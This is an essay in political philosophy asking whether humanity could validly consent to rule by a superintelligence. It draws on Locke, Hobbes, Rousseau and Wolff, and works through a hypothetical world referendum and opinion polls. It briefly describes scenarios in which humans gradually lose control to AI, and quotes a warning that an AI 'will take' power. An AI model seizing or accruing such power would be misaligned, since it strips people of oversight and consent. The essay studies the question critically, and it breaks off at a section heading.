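# Whether Humanity Could Consent to Rule by a Superintelligence

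## What consent is supposed to do, and the case to be tested

Consent of the governed is the doctrine that a government may rule people only if they have agreed to its rule. The English philosopher John Locke gave the doctrine its classic form in 1690, arguing that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody is born under anyone else's command. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Locke held that a government holds power rightfully only if individuals transferred that power to it by consenting. The doctrine now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because some people expect AI systems that could govern better than humans do, and some of those people would let them govern.

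A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one yet. Such a system could do a lot for people without ruling them, such as advising a health ministry or running a power grid on the grid operators' instructions. It becomes a superintelligent ruler when it holds final decision-making power over human affairs, so that no human body has the right to overrule it. A handover is the deliberate transfer of humanity's collective decisions to a superintelligence.

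The word "deliberate" matters because people could also lose control without deciding to. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's views and not the company's, describes how this might happen. Companies that run almost entirely on AI beat their competitors, and human managers and owners give up control when they find that they only slow the business down. Humans then lose their leading position in commerce and perhaps in politics. No one in this scenario asks the public for anything, so the public never has a chance to agree or refuse, whereas a deliberate handover would give it one.

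The idea of handing humanity's future to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) wrote that she had repeatedly met people in San Francisco's AI industry who thought humanity should entrust its future to a benevolent AI, and that it was hard to see where "the consent of most of humanity" came in. Eleven days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. That same week the news site Axios wrote that people inside the AI company Anthropic were sympathetic to ceding some decisions to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the suggestion that he held such a view absurd. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*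 reprints much of his reply, in which he wrote that the old case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". Handover also has defenders, including the blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay *Against Against Handover* treats the state as a service provider that people might reasonably automate.

Teslo's question is about consent to rule by a superintelligence, which is separate from consent to building one. A person could agree to its development and still refuse to be ruled by it. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that prominent researchers regard developing a superintelligence without explicit, humanity-wide consent as an impermissible imposition.

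### Power, legitimacy, authority and obligation

Political power is the ability to make people comply. A gang that controls a neighbourhood has this power. It may collect money and settle quarrels, and residents may obey it for years, without anyone thinking it has a right to any of this.

Political power is legitimate when it is morally permissible to hold and exercise it. A legitimate government does no wrong when it collects taxes or locks up a burglar. Social scientists often use the word differently. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its subjects believed in it, which a researcher could measure with a survey. The moral sense is the one at issue in a handover, because a ruler could win everybody's belief by fraud and still be wrong to rule.

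Authority is the right to rule, including the power to impose duties on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates it with a speed limit. Before a state sets a limit of 55 miles per hour, a careful driver on an empty highway may do nothing wrong at 60. Afterwards, if the state has authority, she has a duty to stay under 55 because the state made the rule. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent because the driver doesn't first have to decide that 55 is the right limit. Political obligation is the corresponding moral duty of subjects to obey.

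Some philosophers deny the common assumption that people have a duty to obey any legitimate state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legitimacy describes one view on which a state may be permitted to issue commands that its citizens have no duty to follow. Foreign affairs provides a familiar partial example. France ought not to interfere when Japan enforces its traffic laws, but the French government has no duty to obey those laws. Similarly, a vote in favour of a superintelligent ruler might make it permissible for the system to run courts and police without giving every person on earth a duty to obey it.

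Expertise does not by itself confer a right to command. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, whereas an order from someone with political authority gives its subjects a reason to do something. A superintelligence would presumably deserve to be believed on most subjects, but inferring a right to command from this would commit what Rost, following the political philosopher David Estlund, calls the "expert/boss fallacy". Knowing better than everyone else what the tax rate should be does not entitle anybody to set it without some further justification, and consent is the oldest candidate for that justification.

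### How agreement changes what is right

Consent makes a surgeon's cut into a stranger's knee treatment rather than assault. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh 2022) gives the example of borrowing and stealing, where the object may leave the house in the same way and only the owner's agreement separates the two. Legal theorists have called this the "moral magic" of consent. Consent is a normative power, meaning the ability to change rights and duties (one's own or someone else's) by following a recognized procedure.

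Consent to surgery permits the surgeon to operate but doesn't oblige the patient to go through with it. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls this permissive consent. A borrower who signs for a loan, by contrast, takes on a duty to repay, and the lender gains a right to the money. This kind of agreement binds the person who gives it, much as a promise does.

Consent to a government has to do both jobs, and it also has to bind the subject to duties that nobody has written yet, which neither the patient's nor the borrower's consent does. In the consent theory of authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority presents it, the subject takes on a duty to obey a broad range of the state's directives, gives the state the power to create further duties for her later, and gives up some of her own power to run her life. A borrower, by contrast, knows on the day of signing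 how much she owes.

The philosophers A. John Simmons and Leslie Green hold that every person has a right not to have duties imposed on her by others, and that she can give up that right only by consenting. If they are correct, a ruler without consent lacks authority, however well it rules. Other philosophers reject this premise and base a government's authority on the good it does.

Medicine shows how strong the consent requirement can be. Plato compared ruling to doctoring, arguing that people who want good government must go to someone able to govern, just as the sick must go to a physician. Modern medical ethics still recognizes the physician's expertise but requires the patient's consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out, a single patient with no medical training can veto an intervention that many expert physicians recommend.

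### What makes consent valid

Valid consent changes what is permitted or owed because the person agreeing is competent, informed and free, and gives a recognizable sign of agreement. A signature at gunpoint therefore creates neither a permission nor a debt. Even valid consent covers only some things, and sometimes the person can take it back. A knee operation and a bank loan show how each condition works.

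Competence comes before the other conditions of consent because it determines whether the person can make the decision at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* treats it as the ability to perform a particular task, so it varies with the decision. A man with early dementia may be able to refuse a flu vaccination but unable to weigh a knee replacement against years of physiotherapy. Age matters too. A bank that lends money to a twelve-year-old usually cannot enforce the debt.

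How much the person must understand is more contested. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires only that she know that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what the request covers. For the last of these, she and the other party must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. The knee patient need not know how the anaesthetic acts on nerve cells, but she does need to know that the surgeon means to replace the joint and not merely look inside it. Singh's criteria are stricter, requiring that the consenter's beliefs be true and complete and that the other party not mislead her. The choice of standard matters because, under the weaker one, a voter would have to understand which powers a superintelligent ruler would receive, but not how it reasons.

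The person must also be free to refuse. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, excludes agreement obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. A borrower who signs a loan agreement because the lender threatened his family does not validly consent. Bad circumstances do not by themselves invalidate consent. A patient with a ruptured appendix has no attractive alternative to surgery, but her consent is valid because the surgeon did not cause the rupture and is not using it to take advantage of her. The hard cases lie between these two, and Singh leaves open whether consent is right "if obtained from someone who is desperate".

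Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication, and Singh describes a difficulty with each view. If consent is purely mental, it is unclear how a private thought could change what somebody else is permitted to do. If it is purely communicative, a patient who signs the wrong form has consented to an operation she never wanted. Political consent needs a visible sign in any case, because officials cannot act on what people privately think.

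A person gives express consent openly, by word, signature or vote. Tacit consent is also actual consent, but a person gives it by silence, inaction or conduct that counts as a sign of agreement, as when a board member says nothing after the chair asks for objections to a meeting date. Locke relied on it to explain how people who never signed anything could have consented to their state. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people have not given but would give in specified circumstances, as when a surgeon assumes that an unconscious car-crash patient would agree to treatment.

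Consent is also limited in scope. Permission to operate on the left knee does not extend to the right knee, or to a kidney the surgeon thinks should be removed. There are also some things that no one can validly consent to. Simmons notes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, to commit a crime or to let someone kill you. Locke thought that consent could never give a government the power to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish its subjects, so on his view no charter could hand over every power.

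The operation and the loan differ in how far consent can be withdrawn. The patient can change her mind before surgery begins, and the surgeon must not go ahead. Once her knee is open, she can no longer simply leave, and the surgeon may do what is needed to close the wound safely. The borrower cannot withdraw at all after spending the money and can only repay it. Which of these consent to a ruler resembles matters a great deal, because the ruler may be in place for centuries.

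### The world vote

Imagine a global referendum, the world vote, on a charter that would give one superintelligence final authority to make and enforce law in every state. No parliament or court could overrule it. Every adult on earth may vote, and officials count the ballots honestly.

The world has about 8.3 billion people, roughly 5.9 billion adults and 2.4 billion children. Suppose that 70% of adults vote on the charter and 80% of voters say yes. Both figures are invented, since no one has ever held a vote like this, and they give the charter a landslide. About 4.1 billion people vote, and humanity divides as follows.

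| Group | People (billions) | Share of everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who vote yes | 3.3 | 40% |
| Adults who vote no | 0.8 | 10% |
| Adults who do not vote | 1.8 | 21% |
| Children | 2.4 | 29% |

Four in five voters have said yes, but they make up only 56% of adults and about 40% of living people. If everyone who voted had said yes, they would still be just under half of humanity. If every adult alive had voted yes, the figure would be 71%. The other 29% are children, whom the charter would govern for longer than anyone else. The table does not include people not yet born.

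Each row raises a different difficulty. The 0.8 billion who voted no clearly refused. The 1.8 billion who stayed at home gave no express sign either way, and may have been content, in despair or unable to get to the polls. The 2.4 billion children had no vote. Even the 3.3 billion yes votes count as valid consent only if the voters were competent, informed and free.

The final assumption is that the superintelligent ruler is benevolent and competent, meaning that it wants what is good for people and can bring it about. This is a large assumption, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that a ruler has these qualities. But there would be ample reason to reject a cruel or incompetent ruler without considering consent, so the assumption lets us test consent on its own. Voters are not assumed to know that the ruler is benevolent and competent. They vote on whatever evidence people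 in their position could have, which may be a long record of good advice, the assurances of the company that built the system, and the system's own account of itself.

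## Asking everyone: why unanimous agreement is out of reach

In the world vote, 0.8 billion adults say no. Consent theory starts from individuals, and on its premises one person's agreement does not bind another, so these adults have not simply lost, as they would have in an election.

In *Second Treatise on Government*, Locke says that people are naturally equal, meaning that no one has more power over others than they have over him. In section 95 he concludes that no one can be "subjected to the political power of another, without his own consent". Suppose Ana votes for the charter and Ben votes against it. If the two are free and equal, Ana has no power over Ben to pass on to a ruler, so her vote gives the ruler power only over herself. A million more votes like hers would not give the ruler power over Ben, because none of those voters had power over him either. In the same way, a surgeon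 would still need a knee patient's own consent even if her whole street voted for the operation.

Locke did not think that a government needed the agreement of all mankind. In the same section, he lets any number of people form a community without asking the rest, because the rest stay as free as they were. (Inside the community the majority then decides, which needs its own defence.) The charter, by contrast, covers every state on earth, so Ben has nowhere to stay as free as he was. A charter that set aside a territory for people who refused would satisfy Locke, but its ruler would govern only those who had agreed. On Locke's premises, ruling everyone requires everyone's consent.

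Some writers use "consent" more loosely for groups. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper in social choice theory (the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions), notes that people have historically understood consent as an individual's act, then sets out principles for deriving society's consent from that of individuals. Under one principle, a proposal should not receive societal consent if only a few voters consent to it, and the number needed depends on the application. The paper adds that readers may think of "approval" instead of "consent" without misreading it. Approval is fine for deciding which actions an energy grid's control system may take without asking a human, but society's approval of the charter does not mean that Ben has given his permission.

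### The arithmetic of one refusal

If only one adult in a million refused, that would be 5,900 people out of 5.9 billion, and the charter would fail.

Suppose each of *N* adults refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For an even chance of unanimity, *p* would have to be about 0.693/*N*, which for 5.9 billion adults is about 1.2 in 10 billion. If each adult had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance of unanimity would be about 0.3%. For a given *p*, the same formula shows that a group of about 0.693/*p* people has an even chance of agreeing unanimously.

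| Chance that each person refuses | Expected refusers among 5.9 billion adults | Group with an even chance of unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 (the share of all adults who vote no in the world vote) | 0.8 billion | 4 people |
| 1 in 100 | 59 million | 69 people |
| 1 in a million | 5,900 | 690,000 people |
| 1.2 in 10 billion | 0.7 | 5.9 billion people |

Refusals are not independent, because whole churches, parties and nations tend to refuse together. For a given average rate of refusal, this clustering makes it more likely that nobody refuses. If everyone on earth followed the same leader, unanimity would depend on one person's decision. So the calculation does not prove that unanimity is impossible. But a single refusal prevents unanimity, so clustering would also have to eliminate refusals made for private reasons or by mistake, such as those of a hermit who signs nothing, a man who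 votes against whatever his brother supports, or a voter who marks the wrong box.

### Why the last votes cost the most

Supporters of the charter could try to win over the refusers, and an 1896 argument by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell gives some reason to think they might succeed. If a public project is worth more than it costs, he argued, there must be a way to divide the cost that leaves everybody better off, so everybody could vote for it. If no such division can be found, the project probably isn't worth having. A benevolent and competent superintelligent ruler would presumably produce enormous gains, which its supporters could offer to share with anyone who hesitated.

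Some people, such as those who believe that only God or only human beings may rule, would refuse no matter how large a share of the gains they were offered. Wicksell was writing about taxes, which people can divide, but they cannot divide final authority in the same way. He also recognized that strict unanimity would let people block a decision out of mere stubbornness, so he settled for approximate unanimity.

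In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what share of a group's votes a rational member would want to require for a decision. They weighed two costs. External costs are what a member expects to suffer from decisions that others make against her wishes. They fall as the required share rises, and reach zero at unanimity because she can then veto anything. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they climb steeply as the share approaches 100%. If a proposal needs 60 signatures out of 100, organizers can pass over a greedy member and ask someone else. If it needs all 100, they can't, and each member does best by signing last.

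Suppose, with invented figures, that the ruler's government would be worth $1,000 to each adult in the world, or $5.9 trillion in all. If one adult in a million demanded a billion dollars for a yes vote, paying those 5,900 holdouts would use up the entire gain.

Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a rational group would settle for less than unanimity in most everyday decisions, but they kept unanimity as the standard for choosing a constitution, the rules for making all later decisions. They thought agreement should be easier there because people who cannot predict which side they will be on in future disputes share an interest in fair rules. The charter is a choice of this kind, but its voters are less uncertain than the theory requires, because a person who objects to rule by a machine already knows that she will object to it in every future dispute. Buchanan and Tullock also expected people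 to demand larger majorities for decisions that could hurt them badly, and accepting a ruler that no one can overrule could hurt them more than almost any other decision.

### Holding the vote

Nobody at present could put the question to 5.9 billion people. The United Nations represents states, and each government has one vote in its General Assembly. The UN keeps no register of voters and cannot order a referendum inside a member country. Governments could set up a special assembly to run the vote, but its members would choose the question, the voting age and the date. A person who had never agreed to the assembly could ask why its choices bind her. Asking everyone to approve the assembly first would raise the same problem, because someone would have to set the terms of that vote too.

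Some governments also control how their citizens vote. In 2019 North Korean state media reported 99.99% turnout in a parliamentary election, with every vote going to the approved candidates. Even if the votes were counted honestly, such a result would not show that people had freely agreed. Leaving North Korea out of the world vote would be no better, because the charter would then apply to millions of people who had no vote.

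Other people are beyond the reach of any ballot. Hundreds of millions lack official proof of identity, and many live in war zones. The Sentinelese, who probably number no more than a few hundred, live on an island in the Indian Ocean, drive visitors away and share no language with outsiders. The Indian government forbids anyone to approach them, partly because ordinary infections could kill them. The charter's organizers could not explain it to them, yet under a unanimity rule their silence would be enough to stop it.

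The organizers would also have to settle on a question, and the result can depend heavily on which alternative it offers. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, measured support for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. In a world vote, a voter might likewise prefer the charter to the world as it is but reject it if the alternative were a superintelligence that only gave advice.

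Translation is another obstacle. In 1967 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 242, which in English calls for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text reads "des territoires occupés", which can mean "from *the* occupied territories", and diplomats have argued ever since over whether the resolution covers all of them. That dispute concerns one phrase in two languages, and the UN had professional translators. The charter would have to be translated into thousands of languages, and voters who approved versions with different meanings would not have agreed to the same thing.

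### What people tell pollsters

No one has held such a vote, so opinion surveys are the closest evidence. Most of them are about building a superintelligence, and only a few come close to the question of being ruled by one.

The best-known poll is from the US. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, released it in October 2025. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The description noted that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Of those questioned, 30% wanted it never developed, and another 34% wanted it developed only after confirmation that people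 could control it and make it safe. Only 16% would have let development go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. When asked about particular risks, 65% called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to build it. That figure was 75% among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, and 49% among those who scored badly.

The campaign overstated the result of this poll. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". In the press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, but the remaining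 95% includes people who were undecided and roughly 11% who were content to leave the matter to normal business.

Newer US polls had similar results. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters from the end of September 2026, in which 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, whose assurances would be part of the evidence voters consider in the world vote.

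Global Dialogues, a recurring international survey run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), came closer to the question of rule. Its ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Told to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Given several ways of settling community matters, 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, while 49.7% preferred one that would explain the issues and leave the decision to them. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Many participants evidently do not infer a right to decide from the ability to decide well, an inference Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy". CIP acknowledges that its sample was limited. Participants needed reliable internet access and came through a recruitment website, and 67% were under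 35.

Polls on human control of AI give similar results in the United States. In a February poll for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), about 83% of 1,004 likely voters agreed that "humanity must remain in control of AI" and that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a British survey about far more modest uses, in which 41% of more than 2,000 adults thought AI dangerous and did not want it in the public sector at all.

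These attitudes may soften. CIP suspects they will change over time, and its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found that public research institutions and family doctors were the only institutions or actors people trusted more than their AI chatbots.

Poll answers like these are not consent, and would not be even if everybody said yes. A person who answers a survey knows that her rights stay the same whatever she says, and to consent she would at least have to know that she was giving consent. Pollsters also question only a sample. They can estimate what a country thinks from 2,000 people, but those 2,000 cannot agree on behalf of the rest. People may also hold these opinions lightly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6%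 named AI as one of their top two issues.

Polls are better evidence that consent is missing than that it exists. On Locke's account, people start out free of any ruler, so they can refuse one without any formal procedure, and a single sincere refusal prevents unanimity. CIP's sample is too young and urban to show what share of humanity would refuse, but hundreds of its participants said "never".

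### "Strong public buy-in"

The Future of Life Institute released its poll alongside a petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It has drawn more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

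The statement requires public support as well as safety, so even a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would have to wait for that support. But it does not set the level of support, specify which public has to give it or name anyone to judge whether it has been reached. It also concerns development rather than rule, and people might accept a superintelligence as an adviser but refuse it as a ruler. Nearly the same two conditions fell short of unanimous support when the Institute's pollsters put them to US voters in February 2026, with 69% agreeing, 24% not sure and 9% disagreeing.

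Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, set out a fuller position before the petition in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues for closing the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, through limits on computing power, strict liability for developers and, in time, international agreements. He doubts that humans could keep control of such a system, writing that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it". But he writes that humanity may one day choose to build more "sovereign" systems that resemble wise and powerful benefactors, once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely. He wants that decision, which he calls irreversible, "made deliberately by humanity as a whole" and not by default in a race between companies and nations.

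Aguirre is asking for a collective decision here, not each person's consent, and he expects people to act on AI through their governments. A decision by "humanity as a whole" could mean a treaty between governments, approval by a majority of the world's voters or the agreement of every adult alive, and only the last would require Ben to agree.

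## What a majority may impose on those who refuse

The charter will never have every adult's agreement, so its supporters must explain why the votes of Ana and 3.3 billion others should bind Ben. Most people who lose an ordinary election accept that the result binds them. Locke, Thomas Hobbes and Jean-Jacques Rousseau each tried to explain why, and in all three accounts the losers are bound by an agreement they made before the vote.

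### The agreement before the vote

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that a body can move in only one direction at a time, so a political body must go where "the greater force" carries it, which he takes to be the consent of the majority. He rejects requiring unanimity for every decision. Illness and business keep people away from any assembly, and those who attend disagree, so a society that required unanimity would break up on the day it began.

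The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), objects that Locke's "force" could mean physical power or moral weight. If Locke means physical power, he is often wrong, because minorities frequently run countries. If he means moral weight, with each person counting equally, he still has to show why the minority owes obedience. The charter makes the physical reading even less attractive, because after a handover the ruler would be the greatest force in the world, whatever the majority wanted.

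Locke also has an argument that doesn't depend on force. The community he describes exists "by the consent of every individual", and each person who joined it took on a duty to the others to accept majority decisions. Suppose Ben joins a chess club that decides things by vote, and the members vote to meet on Thursdays. He wanted Tuesdays, but he has to accept the result because he agreed to join. A neighbour who never joined has no such duty, even if the club has fifty members.

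Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter "Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution", that anyone who voluntarily enters the assembly has tacitly promised to accept what most of it decides. On this view, Ben bound himself to accept the ruler by taking part in the vote, even though he voted against the ruler. But people also vote to protect themselves from a decision that others will make anyway. Some American courts allow a defendant to make a "special appearance" only to argue that the court has no power over him, without accepting its power by coming. Ben could likewise have voted only to oppose the ruler, without agreeing to accept the result.

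Hobbes says more bluntly that people who stay away must submit or remain "in the condition of war", where anyone may destroy them without injustice. But he is describing people who have no state to protect them, and Ben has one on the day of the world vote. If the charter's supporters abolished that state and then offered him Hobbes's choice, they would have created the condition of war themselves.

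Rousseau, in *On the Social Contract* (1762), asks where a hundred people who want a master get the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. His hundred make up 91% of the group, a bigger landslide than the charter's 80%. Majority rule, he answers, is itself something that people have to agree on, and so it "presupposes unanimity on at least one occasion". In *Voting*, a later chapter of the same book, he adds that people who oppose the founding agreement do not invalidate it but remain outside it, as "foreigners among citizens". (He then treats anyone who goes on living in the territory as having submitted, which is a claim about tacit consent.)

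The world's adults have never agreed to settle anything by majority, and a preliminary vote on whether to do so would also need to be unanimous. Under Locke's theory, Ben's country cannot commit him to the charter either, even if he accepted majority rule as its citizen. Later in the *Second Treatise*, Locke writes that people enter a society to live under its own laws, and that a government dissolves itself if it delivers them into the power of another.

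### Majority rule without a prior agreement

Rousseau also argued that citizens remain free when they lose a vote. On his account, the assembly asks citizens whether a proposal fits the general will, the will for the common good that they all share, rather than whether they like it. A citizen who loses the vote learns that he was mistaken about what he himself wanted.

Wolff illustrates the idea with a traveller who wants to go to Boston, mishears the track number and runs for the Philadelphia train. A conductor who pushes him onto the Boston train makes him do what he wanted all along. Wolff rejects the comparison because a conductor knows where the trains go, but a majority can be wrong about the common good. A superintelligent ruler might know the common good as well as the conductor knows the trains. But then the justification for coercion would come from its knowledge, and the vote would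 add nothing. Rousseau couldn't have accepted the charter anyway, since he held that a people cannot give its sovereignty away.

Wolff's own standard is autonomy, by which he means obeying only laws one has made for oneself. He finds only one form of government that preserves it, a direct democracy in which everyone votes on every law and one vote against defeats it. A promise to obey the majority does create an obligation, he says, but the person who makes it has given up his autonomy. People could just as well promise to obey "a daily dictator chosen by lot". This gives Ana's side some support. If the promise is what creates the duty, then voters who promise to obey a superintelligence owe it as much as they would owe a parliament, though Ben has made no such promise.

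By Wolff's standard every existing democracy lacks authority, and he accepts that conclusion. Anyone who thinks Norway's government has some authority over Norwegians who voted against it must believe that something short of unanimity can bind them. The philosophers Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano base this authority on equality. When people have to act together but disagree about what to do, counting every vote equally gives each of them as much say as possible without giving anyone else less. If Ben insists that his view prevail over the views of four other people, he is claiming to count for more than they do. This argument doesn't depend on an earlier promise, and it is probably the best one available to the charter's supporters.

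However, the argument applies only where people need a common decision. Drivers need a single rule about which side of the road to use, but Ben disputes that humanity needs a single ruler. The argument also depends on people having had an equal say in a decision, which is why they should respect it, and the charter would leave them no say in any later decision. Christiano himself holds that a democratic assembly's authority ends when it takes away citizens' equal political rights. Supporters could answer that people would still be one another's equals, because none of them would have a vote. But the losers' reason to accept a decision was that they had a vote.

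### How the world vote differs from a lost election

A common defence of majority rule, which Wolff reports without endorsing, is that over many votes a person is in the majority about as often as in the minority, so he gains more by going along than he loses. Ben cannot expect this, because there is only one vote. Someone on the losing side of a national election can try to persuade his neighbours before the next one, but even if Ben persuaded half the world, they could not vote again unless the charter provided for it.

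The world vote also settles every subject at once. Wolff imagines an American election with four issues on which voters can take three, four, two and three positions. That makes 72 possible platforms, while voters choose among a handful of candidates. The vote on the charter would offer even less choice. If the charter could give the ruler any combination of ten powers, there would be 1,024 possible charters, but the ballot would offer only all ten powers or none. Ben might gladly hand over air traffic control but not criminal law, and neither his no vote nor Ana's yes vote can show which powers they would accept.

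Someone who refused also could not leave. A Portuguese citizen who hates her government's policies can move to Spain, and the chance that people like her will go puts some pressure on the government. Under the charter there would be no other country to move to. There would also be none to compare the ruler's performance with, so even contented subjects would find it hard to know how well they were doing.

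People sometimes defend majority rule as a peaceful substitute for fighting, since the larger side would probably win a war anyway. Advanced AI would weaken this defence. *Against Against Handover* argues that would-be tyrants cannot get away with tyranny today because they need workers and soldiers, and that AI will probably replace both. Once that happens, having more people would do little to help a side win, so a majority could no longer justify its rule on the grounds that it would probably win a fight.

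### What the refusers could claim

Ben might demand a veto for each refuser, which would stop the charter. Poland's parliament, the Sejm, had a similar rule. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session and cancel every law it had passed. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one Sejm passed any laws. Russia and Prussia bribed deputies and worked to preserve the veto because a paralysed neighbour suited them. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

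The Polish deputies could veto ordinary laws, whereas Ben could veto only the founding charter. If he did, existing states would go on governing, so the charter's failure would not by itself cause paralysis. But Wolff notes that when a community bound by unanimity deadlocks, a government with no right to rule may take control. If powerful AI systems already existed, a blocked charter might be followed by rule that nobody had voted on.

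A supermajority requirement gives refusers a weaker form of veto, since many of them must vote together to block a measure. Locke allows a community to require more than a bare majority if its members have expressly agreed to that. Rousseau's *Voting* says the required majority should be closer to unanimity for graver questions and smaller for more urgent ones. The charter is about as grave as a question can be, but its supporters would probably call it urgent as well, and Rousseau gives no formula for weighing gravity against urgency.

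It also matters whether the threshold is a share of votes cast or of all adults. With 80% of votes cast, the charter would meet a two-thirds requirement based on votes but fail one based on all adults, because the yes voters are only 56% of adults. Even if 95% of voters said yes on the same turnout, about 0.2 billion people would still have refused. A high threshold makes it less likely that the majority's support reflects a passing mood or an error, but it is not a reason why those 0.2 billion must obey.

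Secession would leave the refusers with their own government. The philosopher Allen Buchanan divides theories of secession into two kinds. On "primary right" theories, a group may leave simply because it wants to, provided, for example, that most people in its territory agree. On "remedial" theories, which he favours, a group may leave without the state's permission only to escape serious injustice, such as the persistent violation of its members' basic rights or the unjust seizure of its territory. A country whose own voters had rejected the charter could reasonably call its inclusion an unjust seizure of its territory. On the remedial theory, it would then have a claim to leave, however well the ruler behaved afterwards.

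Most of the 0.8 billion would not live in such countries. They would be scattered through every city, often in the same families as yes voters, and giving them a territory would mean moving them there or moving others out. The partition of India in 1947 uprooted around 15 million people, and estimates of the deaths range from about 200,000 to 2 million. A superintelligent ruler might organize the move far better, but it could not make leaving home painless. Any border would also leave some yes voters inside the refusers' territory.

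Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) suggests an arrangement that requires nobody to move. Nozick imagines a region where most people hire the same protection agency while a few "independents" prefer to enforce their own rights. The agency may stop the independents from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, because they might punish the innocent. It must compensate them for this restriction, normally by protecting them against its clients, and it may not interfere in disputes between independents. By analogy, a ruler with authority over Ana could forbid Ben to culture smallpox or build a rival superintelligence, but would have to leave his marriage and his children's schooling alone.

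But almost anything Ben does puts somebody at a little risk. He may drive badly, burn coal or skip a vaccination. A superintelligence would be much better than any human government at tracing such effects, so it would keep finding new and valid reasons to regulate him. Nozick's line between the agency's clients and the independents would need a minimum level of risk below which Ben could be left alone, and the parties would have to agree on that level in advance.

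The charter could instead exempt people who voted no from the ruler's authority in reserved subjects, such as religion, family law or schooling. The United States has exempted members of some religious groups, including the Amish, from Social Security taxes since 1965, on condition that they also give up the benefits. The main objection comes from Hobbes, although he was writing about kings. If a subject alleges that the sovereign has broken the terms and the sovereign denies it, nobody has the authority to decide between them. If the superintelligent ruler interprets the list of reserved subjects, the exemption lasts only as long as the ruler allows. If a human court interprets the list, the ruler no longer has final authority. Hobbes adds that a sovereign who gives up the army keeps the courts "in vain, for want of execution". Refusers who ran their own courts but depended on the ruler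 to enforce judgments would be in the same position.

Compensation avoids these boundary disputes, but if refusers receive $10,000 a year, Ana does better by voting no too, and the ballot stops measuring what people think of the charter. Rousseau had a deeper objection, that there is "no possible compensation for someone who surrenders everything", because a slave's possessions all belong to his master. Ben's case is less extreme, since a benevolent ruler would let him keep his house and money. But the ruler could change the laws that protect his payment, so he would be relying on the ruler's good character, which he declined to do when he voted no.

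### What refusal costs other people

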